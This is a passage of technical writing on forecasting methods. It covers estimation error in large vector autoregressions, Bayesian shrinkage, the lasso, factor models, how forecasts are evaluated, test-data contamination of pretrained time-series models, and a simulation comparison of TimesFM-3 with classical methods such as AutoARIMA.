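Of a million simulated observations, only 6,282 involved a substantial shift between regimes. A forecast was started from each of these, with a smooth transition autoregressive (STAR) model and a linear model of the changes both fitted to the preceding 1,000 observations. The STAR model was more accurate when its coefficients were known, but when they were estimated it lost its advantage beyond 13 steps, even though it had the correct form, plenty of data and the most favourable starting points. The linear model did well because differencing lets it adapt quickly to a new level, as it does after a structural break.

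Forecasters can avoid estimating a separate equation for each regime by looking for similar episodes in the past. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2017) match the latest stretch of data with the closest earlier stretches and forecast from what followed those stretches. Their method did particularly well during the Great Recession. With housing prices added, it beat linear and nonlinear alternatives over 1990–2015.

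Flexible models can also fit noise. Stock and Watson found that the estimated coefficients of their neural networks often did not give the best possible fit to past data. Coefficients that fit better left forecast accuracy unchanged on average, which suggests that much of the extra fit was noise.

Neural networks did much better in a simulation with stronger nonlinearity. Kock and Teräsvirta generated 100 series of 600 observations from a neural network that earlier researchers had fitted to yearly sunspot numbers. One year ahead, a linear autoregression with ten lags had a root mean squared error 33% above that of the true model. The errors of neural networks chosen by two procedures were 17% and 2% above it, though both procedures had the advantage of a list that included the true components. When the networks forecast five years ahead by repeatedly using their own forecasts as inputs,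 a few forecasts exploded, and one procedure's error rose to 181 times that of the true model. Networks fitted to forecast five years ahead directly avoided this, with errors 12% to 13% above the true model's, compared with 31% for an autoregression fitted the same way.

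## What goes wrong with many noisy series?

Nonlinear models often forecast worse than simpler ones because there is too little data to estimate their extra coefficients. A linear VAR has the same problem once it covers more than a handful of series. With N series and p lags, it has N²p coefficients besides the constants, so 20 monthly series with 12 lags need 4,800. Doubling the number of series quadruples the number of coefficients but only doubles the amount of data.

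Each of the 20 equations has 241 unknowns: 240 coefficients on lagged values and a constant. Twenty years of monthly data provide only 240 observations, so least squares has no unique solution. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly, and they give different forecasts.

### The cost of estimation

With 40 years of data, least squares gives unique coefficient estimates but a poor forecast. The one-step forecast error has two parts: the new innovation, with variance σ², and the errors in the estimated coefficients multiplied by the latest values of the regressors.

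The size of the second part follows from a short calculation. Let X be the table of T observations on k regressors, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the regressors. Given X, the coefficient errors have covariance matrix σ²(X′X)⁻¹, so they add σ² times the trace of Σ(X′X)⁻¹ to the error variance. If the regressors are normal with mean zero and independent from one observation to the next, the average of (X′X)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(T − k − 1). The two covariance matrices cancel, which leaves a one-step error variance of

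σ²[1 + k/(T − k − 1)]

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) proves this result. The proof also assumes that the equation is correct and that the innovations are normal, have constant variance and are independent of all the regressors. In a VAR, the regressors are lagged values, which are correlated over time and depend on past innovations, so the formula is only approximate. The formula also ignores the constant and the first p months, which lack a full set of lags.

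With 240 regressors and 480 months of data, the extra term is 240/239, so estimation error roughly doubles the error variance. This increase is not visible in the fit to past data, where the average squared residual is about σ²(1 − k/T), or half of σ². The average squared forecast error is therefore about four times the average squared residual.

| Series (12 lags) | Coefficients in the whole VAR | Added error variance, 20 years of data | Added error variance, 40 years of data |
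|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 108 | 18% | 8% |
| 7 | 588 | 54% | 21% |
| 10 | 1,200 | 101% | 33% |
| 20 | 4,800 | no unique fit | 100% |
| 30 | 10,800 | no unique fit | 303% |

With 40 years of data, going from three series to seven improves forecasts only if the four new series reduce the innovation variance by more than about 11%.

Because Σ cancels, correlation between the regressors does not change the one-step forecast error added by estimating the coefficients. But it does make individual coefficients unreliable, since many combinations fit almost equally well. According to *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026), strong correlation across series and lags is typical in large VARs.

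Real forecasts can be even worse than the formula implies. In *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010) fitted a VAR with seven US series and 13 lags to ten years of monthly data at a time and forecast 1971 to 2003. One month ahead, the VAR's squared errors for employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate were 5.6 to 7.6 times those of a random walk with drift. Twelve months ahead, they were 21 to 47 times as large. Using BIC to choose fewer lags lowered the one-month ratios to between 0.55 and 1.21.

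### Measurement noise

Measurement noise makes a series look less persistent than the process behind it. Suppose the true state of an economy, x, is an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.9 and a variance of 1. A statistical agency publishes y, which is x plus white noise, also with a variance of 1.

The noise doubles the variance of the series but adds nothing to the covariance between dates. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore 0.9/2 = 0.45, and the next two are 0.405 and 0.365. An AR(1) fitted to a long record of y has a coefficient of about 0.45, which implies autocorrelations of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09, so the model matches the series at lag 1 but its autocorrelations then decay too quickly.

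The correct model for y is an ARMA(1,1), with one autoregressive and one moving-average term. Writing u for the innovation in x and w for the noise, subtracting 0.9yₜ₋₁ from yₜ gives

yₜ − 0.9yₜ₋₁ = uₜ + wₜ − 0.9wₜ₋₁

The right-hand side is correlated with its value one step earlier but not with any value before that, so it is an MA(1). Its variance is 0.19 + 1 + 0.81 = 2 and its lag-1 covariance is −0.9. The invertible model with these values has θ₁ = −0.63 and an innovation variance of 1.44.

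The best forecast puts a weight of 0.27 on the latest value and 0.17, 0.11 and 0.07 on the three before it, which averages out some of the noise. The AR(1) puts 0.45 on the latest value and nothing on the rest. Its error variance is 11% higher one step ahead and 16% higher three steps ahead.

A pure autoregression can approximate the ARMA(1,1) by using more lags. But in a VAR with N series, each extra lag adds N² coefficients, so noisy data increase the number of coefficients needed and make each one harder to estimate.

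Noise also makes other series useful for forecasting. If 20 agencies each measure x with independent noise, averaging their figures reduces the noise. The best forecast of one agency's next figure based only on the latest value from each agency has an error variance of 1.23, compared with 1.60 for the AR(1) on that agency's own data. Each figure gets a weight of only 0.9/21, or about 0.04.

### The Minnesota prior

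The remedies for too many coefficients all add an assumption that does not come from the data. Robert Litterman, working at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, assumed that most economic series behave roughly like random walks. He expressed this as a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that describes what the forecaster believes about a coefficient before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives an updated distribution, whose mean is used as the estimate.

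In the Minnesota prior, the coefficient on a series' own first lag has a mean of 1, and every other lag coefficient has a mean of 0. The standard deviations are

τ/ℓ for lag ℓ of the series itself

κτσᵢ/(ℓσⱼ) for lag ℓ of series j in the equation for series i

Here τ (tau) sets the overall tightness, and κ (kappa), which is below 1, makes the prior stricter for coefficients on other series. Dividing by ℓ makes it stricter for more distant lags. The ratio σᵢ/σⱼ adjusts for differences in units by comparing the typical sizes of unexpected movements in the two series. The constant has no informative prior.

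If the innovation variance is known, the estimates for equation i minimise

Σ eₜ² + σᵢ² Σ (a − m)²/s²

The first sum runs over the residuals, and the second over the coefficients a, which have prior means m and standard deviations s. With τ and κ both at 0.2 and all series on the same scale, s is 0.2 for a series' own first lag and 0.04 for another series' first lag. Suppose the least-squares coefficient on another series' first lag is 0.3, with a standard error of 0.1. If the regressors are uncorrelated, the prior shrinks this estimate to about 0.04.

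Keeping the less important variables and putting a prior on the coefficients can give better estimates than leaving those variables out. Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, argues that excluding a variable treats its coefficient as known to be zero, while ordinary inclusion treats it as completely unknown. He simulated regressions with six possible predictors of declining importance. With 13 observations and a large error variance, the squared error of the coefficients was 4.23 using all six without a prior, 0.90 using only the most important, and 0.62 using all six with the correct prior. A prior with standard deviations twice as large as they should have been still gave 0.81.

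Litterman then applied the method to seven quarterly US series with six lags, which gave each equation 43 coefficients. For 1971–1975, least squares forecasts of unemployment had a root mean squared error 1.62 times that of a no-change forecast, averaged over horizons of one to eight quarters. Adding the prior lowered this ratio to 0.76 for unemployment, and from 1.20 to 0.70 for output growth.

He had picked the best tightness using those same years, so he kept it fixed for a second test on 1976–1979. The Bayesian VAR beat ARIMA for output growth, inflation and unemployment at every horizon from two to eight quarters. For unemployment, though, a plain single-series autoregression did even better, with less than half the Bayesian VAR's error at eight quarters. Four years of data are too few to rank the methods in general.

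### Bayesian VARs with more than 100 series

Bańbura and colleagues extended the approach to 131 monthly series with 13 lags, so each equation had 1,704 coefficients to estimate from 120 months of data. They tightened the prior as the model grew, choosing τ so that every model fitted the 1960s as well as a three-series VAR estimated by least squares. This gave a τ of 0.262 for seven series and 0.035 for 131. The table gives mean squared errors relative to a random walk with drift.

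| Series and horizon | 3 series, least squares | 7 series, prior | 20 series, prior | 131 series, prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Prices, 1 month | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Interest rate, 1 month | 1.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Employment, 12 months | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Prices, 12 months | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Interest rate, 12 months | 2.59 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.93 |

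Most of the improvement comes with the first 20 series. Part of it arises because the three-series model has too many lags for ten years of data. With lags chosen by BIC, that model's one-month ratios fall to 0.73, 0.55 and 0.99, still above those of the largest model. Aptech's *Replication*, with data up to January 2026, also finds no loss of accuracy as the model grows from 3 series to 68.

Such heavy shrinkage works because macroeconomic series largely move together. If many series carry the same signal, the model can recover it by giving each one a small coefficient.

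The prior does harm when its assumptions are far from the truth. In the earlier wheat example, each town's price depends on the other town's last price with a weight of 0.3. At the settings above, that weight is 7.5 prior standard deviations from zero, so the model would need a lot of data to learn it. Centring the prior on a random walk is also wrong for series that return quickly to a mean, so Bańbura and colleagues set the prior mean of the first lag to 0 for those series.

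For interest rates a year ahead, even the large models in the table were less accurate than the random walk. Adding a second prior that pulls the whole system towards a VAR in differences reduced the ratio for 131 series from 1.93 to 0.92.

### Lasso

The lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) assumes instead that most coefficients are zero or close to it. For each equation, it minimises

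(1/T) Σ eₜ² + 2λ Σ |a|

where λ (lambda) is the penalty. The Minnesota prior penalises squared distances, so it shrinks coefficients without making them exactly zero. The lasso penalises absolute values. If the regressors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, it moves each least-squares estimate towards zero by λ and stops at zero. A λ of 0.1 turns 0.45 into 0.35 and 0.06 into 0.

Kock and Callot (2013), in *Oracle Inequalities for High Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, proved what this can achieve in a stationary VAR with independent normal innovations. With high probability, the average squared gap between the lasso's fitted values and those from the true coefficients is at most a constant times

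sλ²/κ²

Here s is the number of nonzero coefficients in the equation, and κ now measures how distinct the regressors are from one another. Apart from logarithmic factors, λ² shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The estimation error therefore grows in proportion to the number of relevant coefficients, but only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The lasso is almost as precise as least squares would be if we knew in advance which coefficients were nonzero. It also keeps every relevant variable, provided none of the nonzero coefficients is too small.

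The guarantee is much weaker in samples of ordinary size. For 20 series with a variance of 1, 12 lags and 480 months, the λ in the theorem is about 850, but any λ above about 1 sets every coefficient to zero. The theorem describes how the error behaves as the record grows. Kock and Callot chose λ by BIC in their simulations.

In one of those simulations, each of 100 series depended only on its own last value, with a coefficient of 0.5. The model was fitted with the adaptive lasso, which runs the lasso once and then again with lighter penalties on the coefficients that came out large. With 500 observations, this method kept all 100 relevant coefficients and only about 34 of the 9,900 irrelevant ones. With 50 observations, it kept only 30% of the relevant ones.

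*Regularized Estimation of High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions with Weakly Dependent Innovations* (Masini, Medeiros and Mendes, 2019) extends the theory to heavy-tailed innovations, changing variances, and coefficients that are mostly small instead of exactly zero. But the lasso still works better with a few large effects than with many small ones. With the 20 agencies, every figure should get the same weight of 0.04. A lasso that keeps only three agencies discards useful data, and a slightly different sample could lead it to keep another three.

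### Choosing the penalty from the data

The λ in most of these theorems depends on unknown quantities, such as the true variances or the strength of the dependence over time. Forecasters usually pick λ by BIC or by testing several values on held-out data, and the theorems don't cover either choice.

*Data-Driven Tuning Parameter Selection for High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (Kock, Pedersen and Sørensen, 2024) gives a rule for setting the penalty from the data alone. The rule starts from a penalty level that depends on the number of observations and candidate coefficients, then multiplies it for each coefficient by the root mean square of the product of the residual and the regressor. The first round uses the series itself in place of the residuals, and each later round uses the residuals from the previous fit. The paper runs 15 updates.

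They prove that the typical error in an equation's fitted values is then of order √(s log(NT)/T), the same rate that earlier work proved for penalties that can't be computed in practice. The proof allows fairly heavy tails and some changes in variance, but requires stationarity and few nonzero coefficients. For the 20 series above, the rule gives a λ of about 0.23 if the residuals also have a variance of 1. That is usable but still strict enough to remove many modest effects.

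Kock and colleagues tested the rule on 127 monthly US series, forecasting one month ahead for the ten years to April 2022. The average squared error of a one-lag VAR estimated by least squares was 40% higher than the lasso's. With more lags, least squares repeatedly had no unique solution. The square-root lasso, a variant, did 3% to 4% better on average than the one-lag lasso, but in the most difficult months it did worse than refitting the selected variables by least squares. The test did not include a separate autoregression for each series, so it does not show how much the other 126 series contributed.

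The lasso also shrinks large coefficients unnecessarily, which biases them toward zero. To reduce this bias, *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* repeatedly applies a squared penalty that becomes lighter on large coefficients. In its simulations, the method reduced the bias and forecast well compared with the lasso and the adaptive lasso.

### Factor models

A factor model assumes that a few common movements drive most of the series:

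xᵢₜ = bᵢ₁f₁ₜ + … + bᵢᵣfᵣₜ + eᵢₜ

Each f is a common factor, such as the business cycle, and each b measures how strongly series i responds to it. The remainder e is specific to the series. Forecasters usually estimate the factors by principal components, choosing the r factors and weights that minimise the sum of squared remainders across all series and dates. They then forecast from the factors and a few lags of the target series. No penalty is necessary because the number of factors limits the number of coefficients.

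This suits the 20 agencies exactly. Their average is a good estimate of the one factor, x, and a regression on the average needs one coefficient instead of 20. With only five years of monthly data, estimation error raises the regression's one-step error variance from 1.23 to 1.25, by the earlier approximation. It raises the variance for least squares with 20 separate coefficients to 1.86, which is worse than ignoring the other agencies.

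Chen and Wang point out that the method needs strong factors and limited dependence among the remainders. It also assumes that whatever moves most of the series helps to predict the target. If an airline's costs depend on the oil price, and oil is one of 131 series, the leading factors may barely reflect it, whereas the lasso could select that series directly.

Bańbura and colleagues also forecast with a small VAR of their three target series plus three factors from the full data set. With lags chosen by BIC, its one-month ratios were 0.52 for employment, 0.52 for prices and 0.97 for the interest rate, compared with 0.46, 0.50 and 0.75 for the 131-series Bayesian VAR. At twelve months, the factor model was worse for employment and prices but better for the interest rate, at 1.46 against 1.93. With 13 lags and no shrinkage, the factor model's one-month ratios rose to between 2.4 and 3.0, because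 each equation then had 79 coefficients to estimate for six series from ten years of data.

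## How well do these models forecast single series over short horizons?

Estimation error also affects models of a single series, because software has to choose the model's orders and estimate its coefficients from one record. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the data, and measuring it requires a test that is fair to every method.

### Testing from several origins

A fair test recreates the task a forecaster would have faced in the past. The tester picks a past date, called the origin, fits the model to data up to that date, forecasts the next h values and records the errors, then repeats the process from later origins. With ten years of monthly data, for example, the tester could forecast the following 12 months from the end of years seven, eight and nine. Results from a single origin may mostly reflect one unusual year. Extra origins add less evidence when their forecast periods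 overlap, because some of the same outcomes are used to judge more than one forecast.

The choice of series also affects which model looks best. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which choosing four favourable data sets could make 46% of the models look like the best available. They also note that tests of pretrained models usually cover many series but forecast each from only one origin.

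The test should also include strong simple methods, such as the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing and an average of several methods' forecasts, because beating only a badly chosen ARIMA model proves little.

### Measuring the errors

Errors in units sold and errors in percentage points can't be averaged directly. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) solves this by dividing a forecast's average error by that of a naive forecast over the fitting period:

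MASE = (average of |outcome − forecast| over the horizon) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the record)

For non-seasonal data, m is 1. If a shop's monthly sales differ on average by 10 units from the same month a year earlier, and a forecast misses by 8 units on average, the forecast's MASE is 0.8.

A forecast with a MASE above 1 is not necessarily worse than the naive one. For non-seasonal data, the denominator is a one-step error, but the numerator may average errors over twelve steps. Over twelve steps, the best possible forecast has a MASE of about 2.4 for a random walk with normal shocks and about 1.23 for the AR(1) that returns to 100. MASE is therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same series.

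The basic measure of a prediction interval is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. An 80% interval can have the right coverage on average but the wrong coverage for each kind of series, such as 60% for one and 100% for another. Very wide intervals can achieve high coverage without being useful, so some testers add a score that penalises both width and misses.

### When the test data are in the training data

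A further problem is that a pretrained model may have been trained on the test data, whereas a classical model is fitted only to the record that the tester supplies. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 data sets through the publications of 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Lag-Llama's training data, for instance, included a set of Australian electricity demand series that served as unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Data sets also circulate under several names, which makes overlaps hard to find.

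Leakage can also be indirect. A model trained on German share prices through 2020 has learned something about the US market in March 2020, even if its training data included no US prices. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid that trained a model on bus, road and train data but not on the metro series. The average error for the metro was 248 when the training data extended into the test period and 439 when they ended before it.

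The size of the effect in released models is less clear. Aksu and colleagues compared a version of the pretrained model Moirai whose training data contained 0.1% of the test data with a version trained without the overlap. The first version's percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones. The rest of the training data also differed, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

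Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect for Chronos. They compared its forecasts for US rain gauges in its training data with its forecasts for nearby gauges outside it, over the same years. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, they estimated that any advantage from training on a record was at most 5% to 6% of the model's loss, the measure that training minimises. The test could reliably detect only a gap of 11.5% or more, and covered one model family and one kind of data.

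They also added copies of series to the training data of several models. TimesFM improved noticeably on a series after 10 exposures to exact copies, 20 to blends with other series, or 40 to near-duplicates. Moirai showed no such effect even after 320 exposures, so finding no effect in one model does not rule it out in another.

Testers can avoid most of this by simulating new series or using data recorded after training ended. Newer data may be easier or harder to forecast for unrelated reasons, as Yang and colleagues found with recent rainfall, but this does not matter when every method forecasts the same data.

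### What the M competitions found

Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, traces the earliest substantial comparison of forecasting methods on common data to David Reid's doctoral work at Nottingham. In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported that simple methods such as exponential smoothing were at least as accurate as ARIMA. Makridakis recalls in Foresight's *M4 Competition* that leading statisticians blamed the result on the pair's inability to use the sophisticated methods. He responded by organising the first M competition, in which experts could submit their own forecasts.

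Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) report that simple methods beat Box–Jenkins ARIMA models in the first two Makridakis forecasting competitions. Theta won the third, published in 2000. This method in effect adds half the slope of a fitted trend line to simple exponential smoothing. Its average percentage error was about one percentage point lower than that of Box–Jenkins ARIMA.

The fourth competition, M4, covered 100,000 series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far Reaching Contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network by Slawek Smyl of Uber, was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark, which averaged three exponential smoothing methods. None of the six purely machine-learning entries beat that benchmark.

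Simple exponential smoothing is a special case of ARIMA, so ARIMA can forecast worse only because of how forecasters choose and estimate the model. Simple methods give them fewer choices to get wrong. Combining forecasts works well because different methods make partly different errors. If two unbiased forecasts have equal error variances and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them lowers the error variance by 10%. Equal weights also don't have to be estimated.

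### Nine known processes

With simulated data, a tester knows which model is correct and can be sure that no pretrained model was trained on the series. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series, 200 for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations). They compared Google's pretrained model TimesFM-3 with seasonal naive, Theta, AutoETS (automatic exponential smoothing), AutoARIMA, and the average of the Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA forecasts, forecasting 12 steps ahead. The classical methods were given the true seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 was given only the observations.

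They fixed the processes, methods, measures and tests on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts, though they kept the protocol in their own archive instead of an outside registry. The table gives the average MASE for two of the lengths. "Naive" means seasonal naive for the two seasonal processes.

| Process | 24 values: naive | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 | 96 values: naive | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
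|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| ARMA(1,1) | 1.91 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.81 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 4.41 | 5.28 | 4.66 | 4.13 | 3.94 | 4.02 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.28 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 1.14 | 1.57 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Level with a break | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
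| Logistic growth | 5.42 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.66 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| Intermittent demand | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | 1.55 | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and AutoARIMA in 10. In the preregistered pairwise tests, TimesFM-3 was significantly better than AutoARIMA in 11 combinations and worse in 9. The other 16 showed no clear difference, but the tests would probably have missed differences smaller than about 6%. TimesFM-3 beat the average of the classical methods in 27 combinations and lost in 3.

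Ebrahim and colleagues predicted that classical methods would win on the first five processes, where a classical model is correct, and that they would win by the most in the shortest series. The opposite happened in series with 24 observations.

### A correct model may still be impossible to estimate

The monthly seasonal ARIMA model from the shop example shows why. In that model, each year-on-year change depends partly on the change a year earlier, with a coefficient of 0.5. A record of 24 months contains only 12 year-on-year changes, and no two of them are a year apart, so the data provide almost no information about the coefficient, even if the forecaster knows that the model is correct. A record of 48 months contains 24 pairs of changes a year apart.

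With four or more yearly cycles, AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on data from the seasonal ARIMA process and 4% to 12% lower on data from the seasonal exponential smoothing process. With two cycles, AutoARIMA did not select a seasonal model for any series from either process, and TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower on the seasonal ARIMA data. All these comparisons were preregistered.

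AutoETS forecast poorly even on data from its own model family. With two cycles of seasonal exponential smoothing data, its MASE was 3.03, about 2.7 times that of seasonal naive. It too never selected a seasonal model for these series, and AICc's penalty for extra parameters helps to explain why. A simple additive seasonal model has about 15 parameters, including the starting seasonal values, while the non-seasonal version has three. With 24 observations, the seasonal model has the lower AICc only if it cuts the residual variance by a factor of about 31. With 48 observations, a factor of 2.2 is enough, and AutoETS selected a seasonal model every time.

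Seasonal naive avoids the problem because it estimates nothing, though it does need the correct period, which the analyst usually knows for monthly data.

Having to choose the orders makes ARIMA forecasts of short series less accurate, even without seasonality. In an analysis added after the main results, Ebrahim and colleagues gave an ARIMA model the true orders and estimated only its coefficients. For the AR(1) with 24 observations, its MASE was 1.35, compared with 1.42 for TimesFM-3 and 1.49 for AutoARIMA. Across the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, having to choose the orders raised AutoARIMA's error by 10% to 14% with 24 observations. With 200 observations of the AR(1), AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 were both within about 3% of the best possible score.

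For the seasonal ARIMA process with two cycles, estimation failed to converge for 156 of the 200 series even when the orders were known. A forecaster who has the right model family can therefore still choose the wrong orders, or have too little data to estimate the coefficients even with the right ones.

More data does not help when the method is wrong for the process. Theta's error on the seasonal ARIMA data rose from 1.94 with 48 observations to 4.16 with 200, because Theta estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole record while the true pattern drifts. Accuracy can also depend on the software. With 96 observations of the same process, AutoETS had an error of 2.41 in a Python package and 1.04 in R, because the Python version's optimiser settled on a poor value for one parameter.

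### How bad is the worst case?

An organisation that forecasts thousands of varied series may care more about avoiding very bad forecasts than about average accuracy. Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's error by the error of the best method for the same process and length, a measure they defined after seeing the results.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-cycle cases |
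|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was never far behind the best method, but the four other pretrained models tested were less dependable. Their worst ratios ranged from 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 to 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt.

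AutoARIMA's error ratio depends heavily on the method it is compared with. On the seasonal ARIMA data with two cycles, its error was 2.22 times that of the best method, seasonal naive with the true period, but only 1.73 times that of TimesFM-3.

In a further analysis, Ebrahim and colleagues drew new coefficients for every series, which raised TimesFM-3's worst ratio to 1.56 and left the lowest classical one at 2.12. They then let the classical methods use a seasonal period only if a test detected seasonality. The test could not run on only two cycles, so seasonal naive lost the period and its error on the seasonal ARIMA data rose from 1.09 to 4.26. AutoARIMA's error there stayed at 2.30, but its worst ratio fell to 1.58, almost the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, because the best forecast it was compared with had become worse.

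### Breaks, saturation and changing volatility

None of the classical methods in the study correctly models a series whose level jumps by ten standard deviations 70% of the way through. On such series, TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method with 48 and 96 observations, by about 5%, but not with 24 or 200. Its advantage was larger for prediction intervals. The jump inflated the classical methods' variance estimates, so their 80% intervals contained at least 97% of the outcomes. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%.

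For logistic growth, the ranking of the methods depended on the length of the series. AutoARIMA was most accurate with 24 observations. With 48, TimesFM-3 was most accurate, and its error was 23% lower than the best classical method's. Theta was most accurate with 96 observations, and with 200 the naive forecast was slightly more accurate than TimesFM-3.

For the AR(1) with changing volatility, AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 were about equally accurate. AutoARIMA's 80% intervals contained 76% of the outcomes and TimesFM-3's contained 81%.

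TimesFM-3's coverage, averaged over all nine processes, was between 80% and 83% at every length, but it ranged from 58% to 92% across individual combinations of process and length. Every method's intervals were unreliable for at least one process.

### Intermittent demand and the choice of error measure

In the intermittent series, 70% of the values are zero and the rest average 5, like sales of a rarely needed spare part. TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but a forecast of zero for every month had a lower MASE than either.

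This happens because forecasting the median, which is zero here, minimizes average absolute error. Always forecasting zero gives an average absolute error of 1.5, compared with about 2.1 for forecasting the true mean of 1.5, but a shop that followed the zero forecast would never stock the part. The mean has the lower average squared error, at 6.45 compared with 8.7 for zero.

After the main comparison, Ebrahim and colleagues tested the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles as its forecast instead of the median. Its squared error was then about the same as that of the historical average and of methods designed for intermittent demand. The quantiles of the past data predicted the whole distribution slightly more accurately than TimesFM-3's quantiles at every length. The values in this simulation are independent over time, which favours such simple benchmarks.

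Yang and colleagues had the same problem with daily rainfall, where MASE could hardly distinguish good models from bad ones. About 73% of the days were dry, so most median forecasts were zero, and Chronos models of very different sizes had identical MASE values for at least 97% of the records.

### Do the results hold beyond 12 steps?

In another later analysis, Ebrahim and colleagues extended the simulations to 48 steps, and TimesFM-3 no longer had an advantage in the worst case. The table gives the worst ratios, excluding logistic growth.

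| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

The models failed more seriously on the logistic series. With 200 observations, the series had already levelled off near 200 when the forecast began, but TimesFM-3 forecast a decline to 128 by step 48, and TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast declines. TimesFM-3's MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for the naive forecast. Nobody has established why the models forecast declines, but comparing the forecasts with the recent level would have exposed the problem.

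### Real monthly series

Simulated series are cleaner than real ones, so Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the methods on 1,000 monthly series from M4. They chose series with at least 120 past observations and forecast 18 months ahead from up to three origins each. They preregistered this test, but the other columns in the table come from later analyses. For the second column, they gave each method only the last 24 months before the official M4 test period. The last column covers 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. All figures are average MASE.

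| Method | M4, up to three origins | M4, last 24 months only | M4, full history | US economic series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.914 | 1.046 | 0.929 | 0.607 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.923 | 1.175 | 0.939 | 0.540 |
| AutoETS | 0.951 | 1.129 | 0.966 | 0.572 |
| Theta | 0.970 | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.602 |
| Average of the three above | 0.907 | 1.096 | 0.929 | 0.556 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.280 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 0.896 |

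With long histories, TimesFM-3, AutoARIMA and the classical average were statistically indistinguishable. AutoARIMA had a large lead on simulated seasonal data but not on real series, perhaps because they mix trend, seasonality and noise in other proportions. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals were somewhat too narrow, containing 76.5% of the outcomes.

With only two years of data, TimesFM-3 was ahead, as in the simulations. But seasonal naive was the worst method here, although it had been the best for simulated seasonal ARIMA data of this length. AutoARIMA's worst-case ratio in the simulations is therefore a poor guide to how it would compare on typical monthly data.

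In the official M4 test period, four of the original 2018 entries beat all five pretrained models on the competition's combined error score. TimesFM-3 was level with the entries ranked fifth to seventh. M4 has been public for years, so some of the pretrained models' training data may include it. TimesFM-3's documented training data exclude M4's monthly series, but its synthetic training data are undocumented.

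The US economic series avoid most of this problem, because the test period falls after TimesFM-3's documented training data. AutoARIMA had the lowest average error, but the difference from TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. The median errors were close, at 0.411 for AutoARIMA and 0.426 for TimesFM-3. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average error, such as when it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates much too far. All 101 forecasts cover the same 18 months of one economy, so they provide less evidence than 101 independent tests would.

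Ebrahim and colleagues could not reliably use the simulations to predict whether TimesFM-3 or AutoARIMA would do better on a particular real series. They matched each M4 series with the ten most similar simulated ones and based their predictions on those matches, but the predictions had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual results.

When accuracy is this close, the choice of model can depend on speed and licensing. On 96-month seasonal series, AutoARIMA took about 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, while TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on a 12-thread processor. However, the licence for TimesFM-3's weights does not allow commercial use.

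### Learning which orders forecast well

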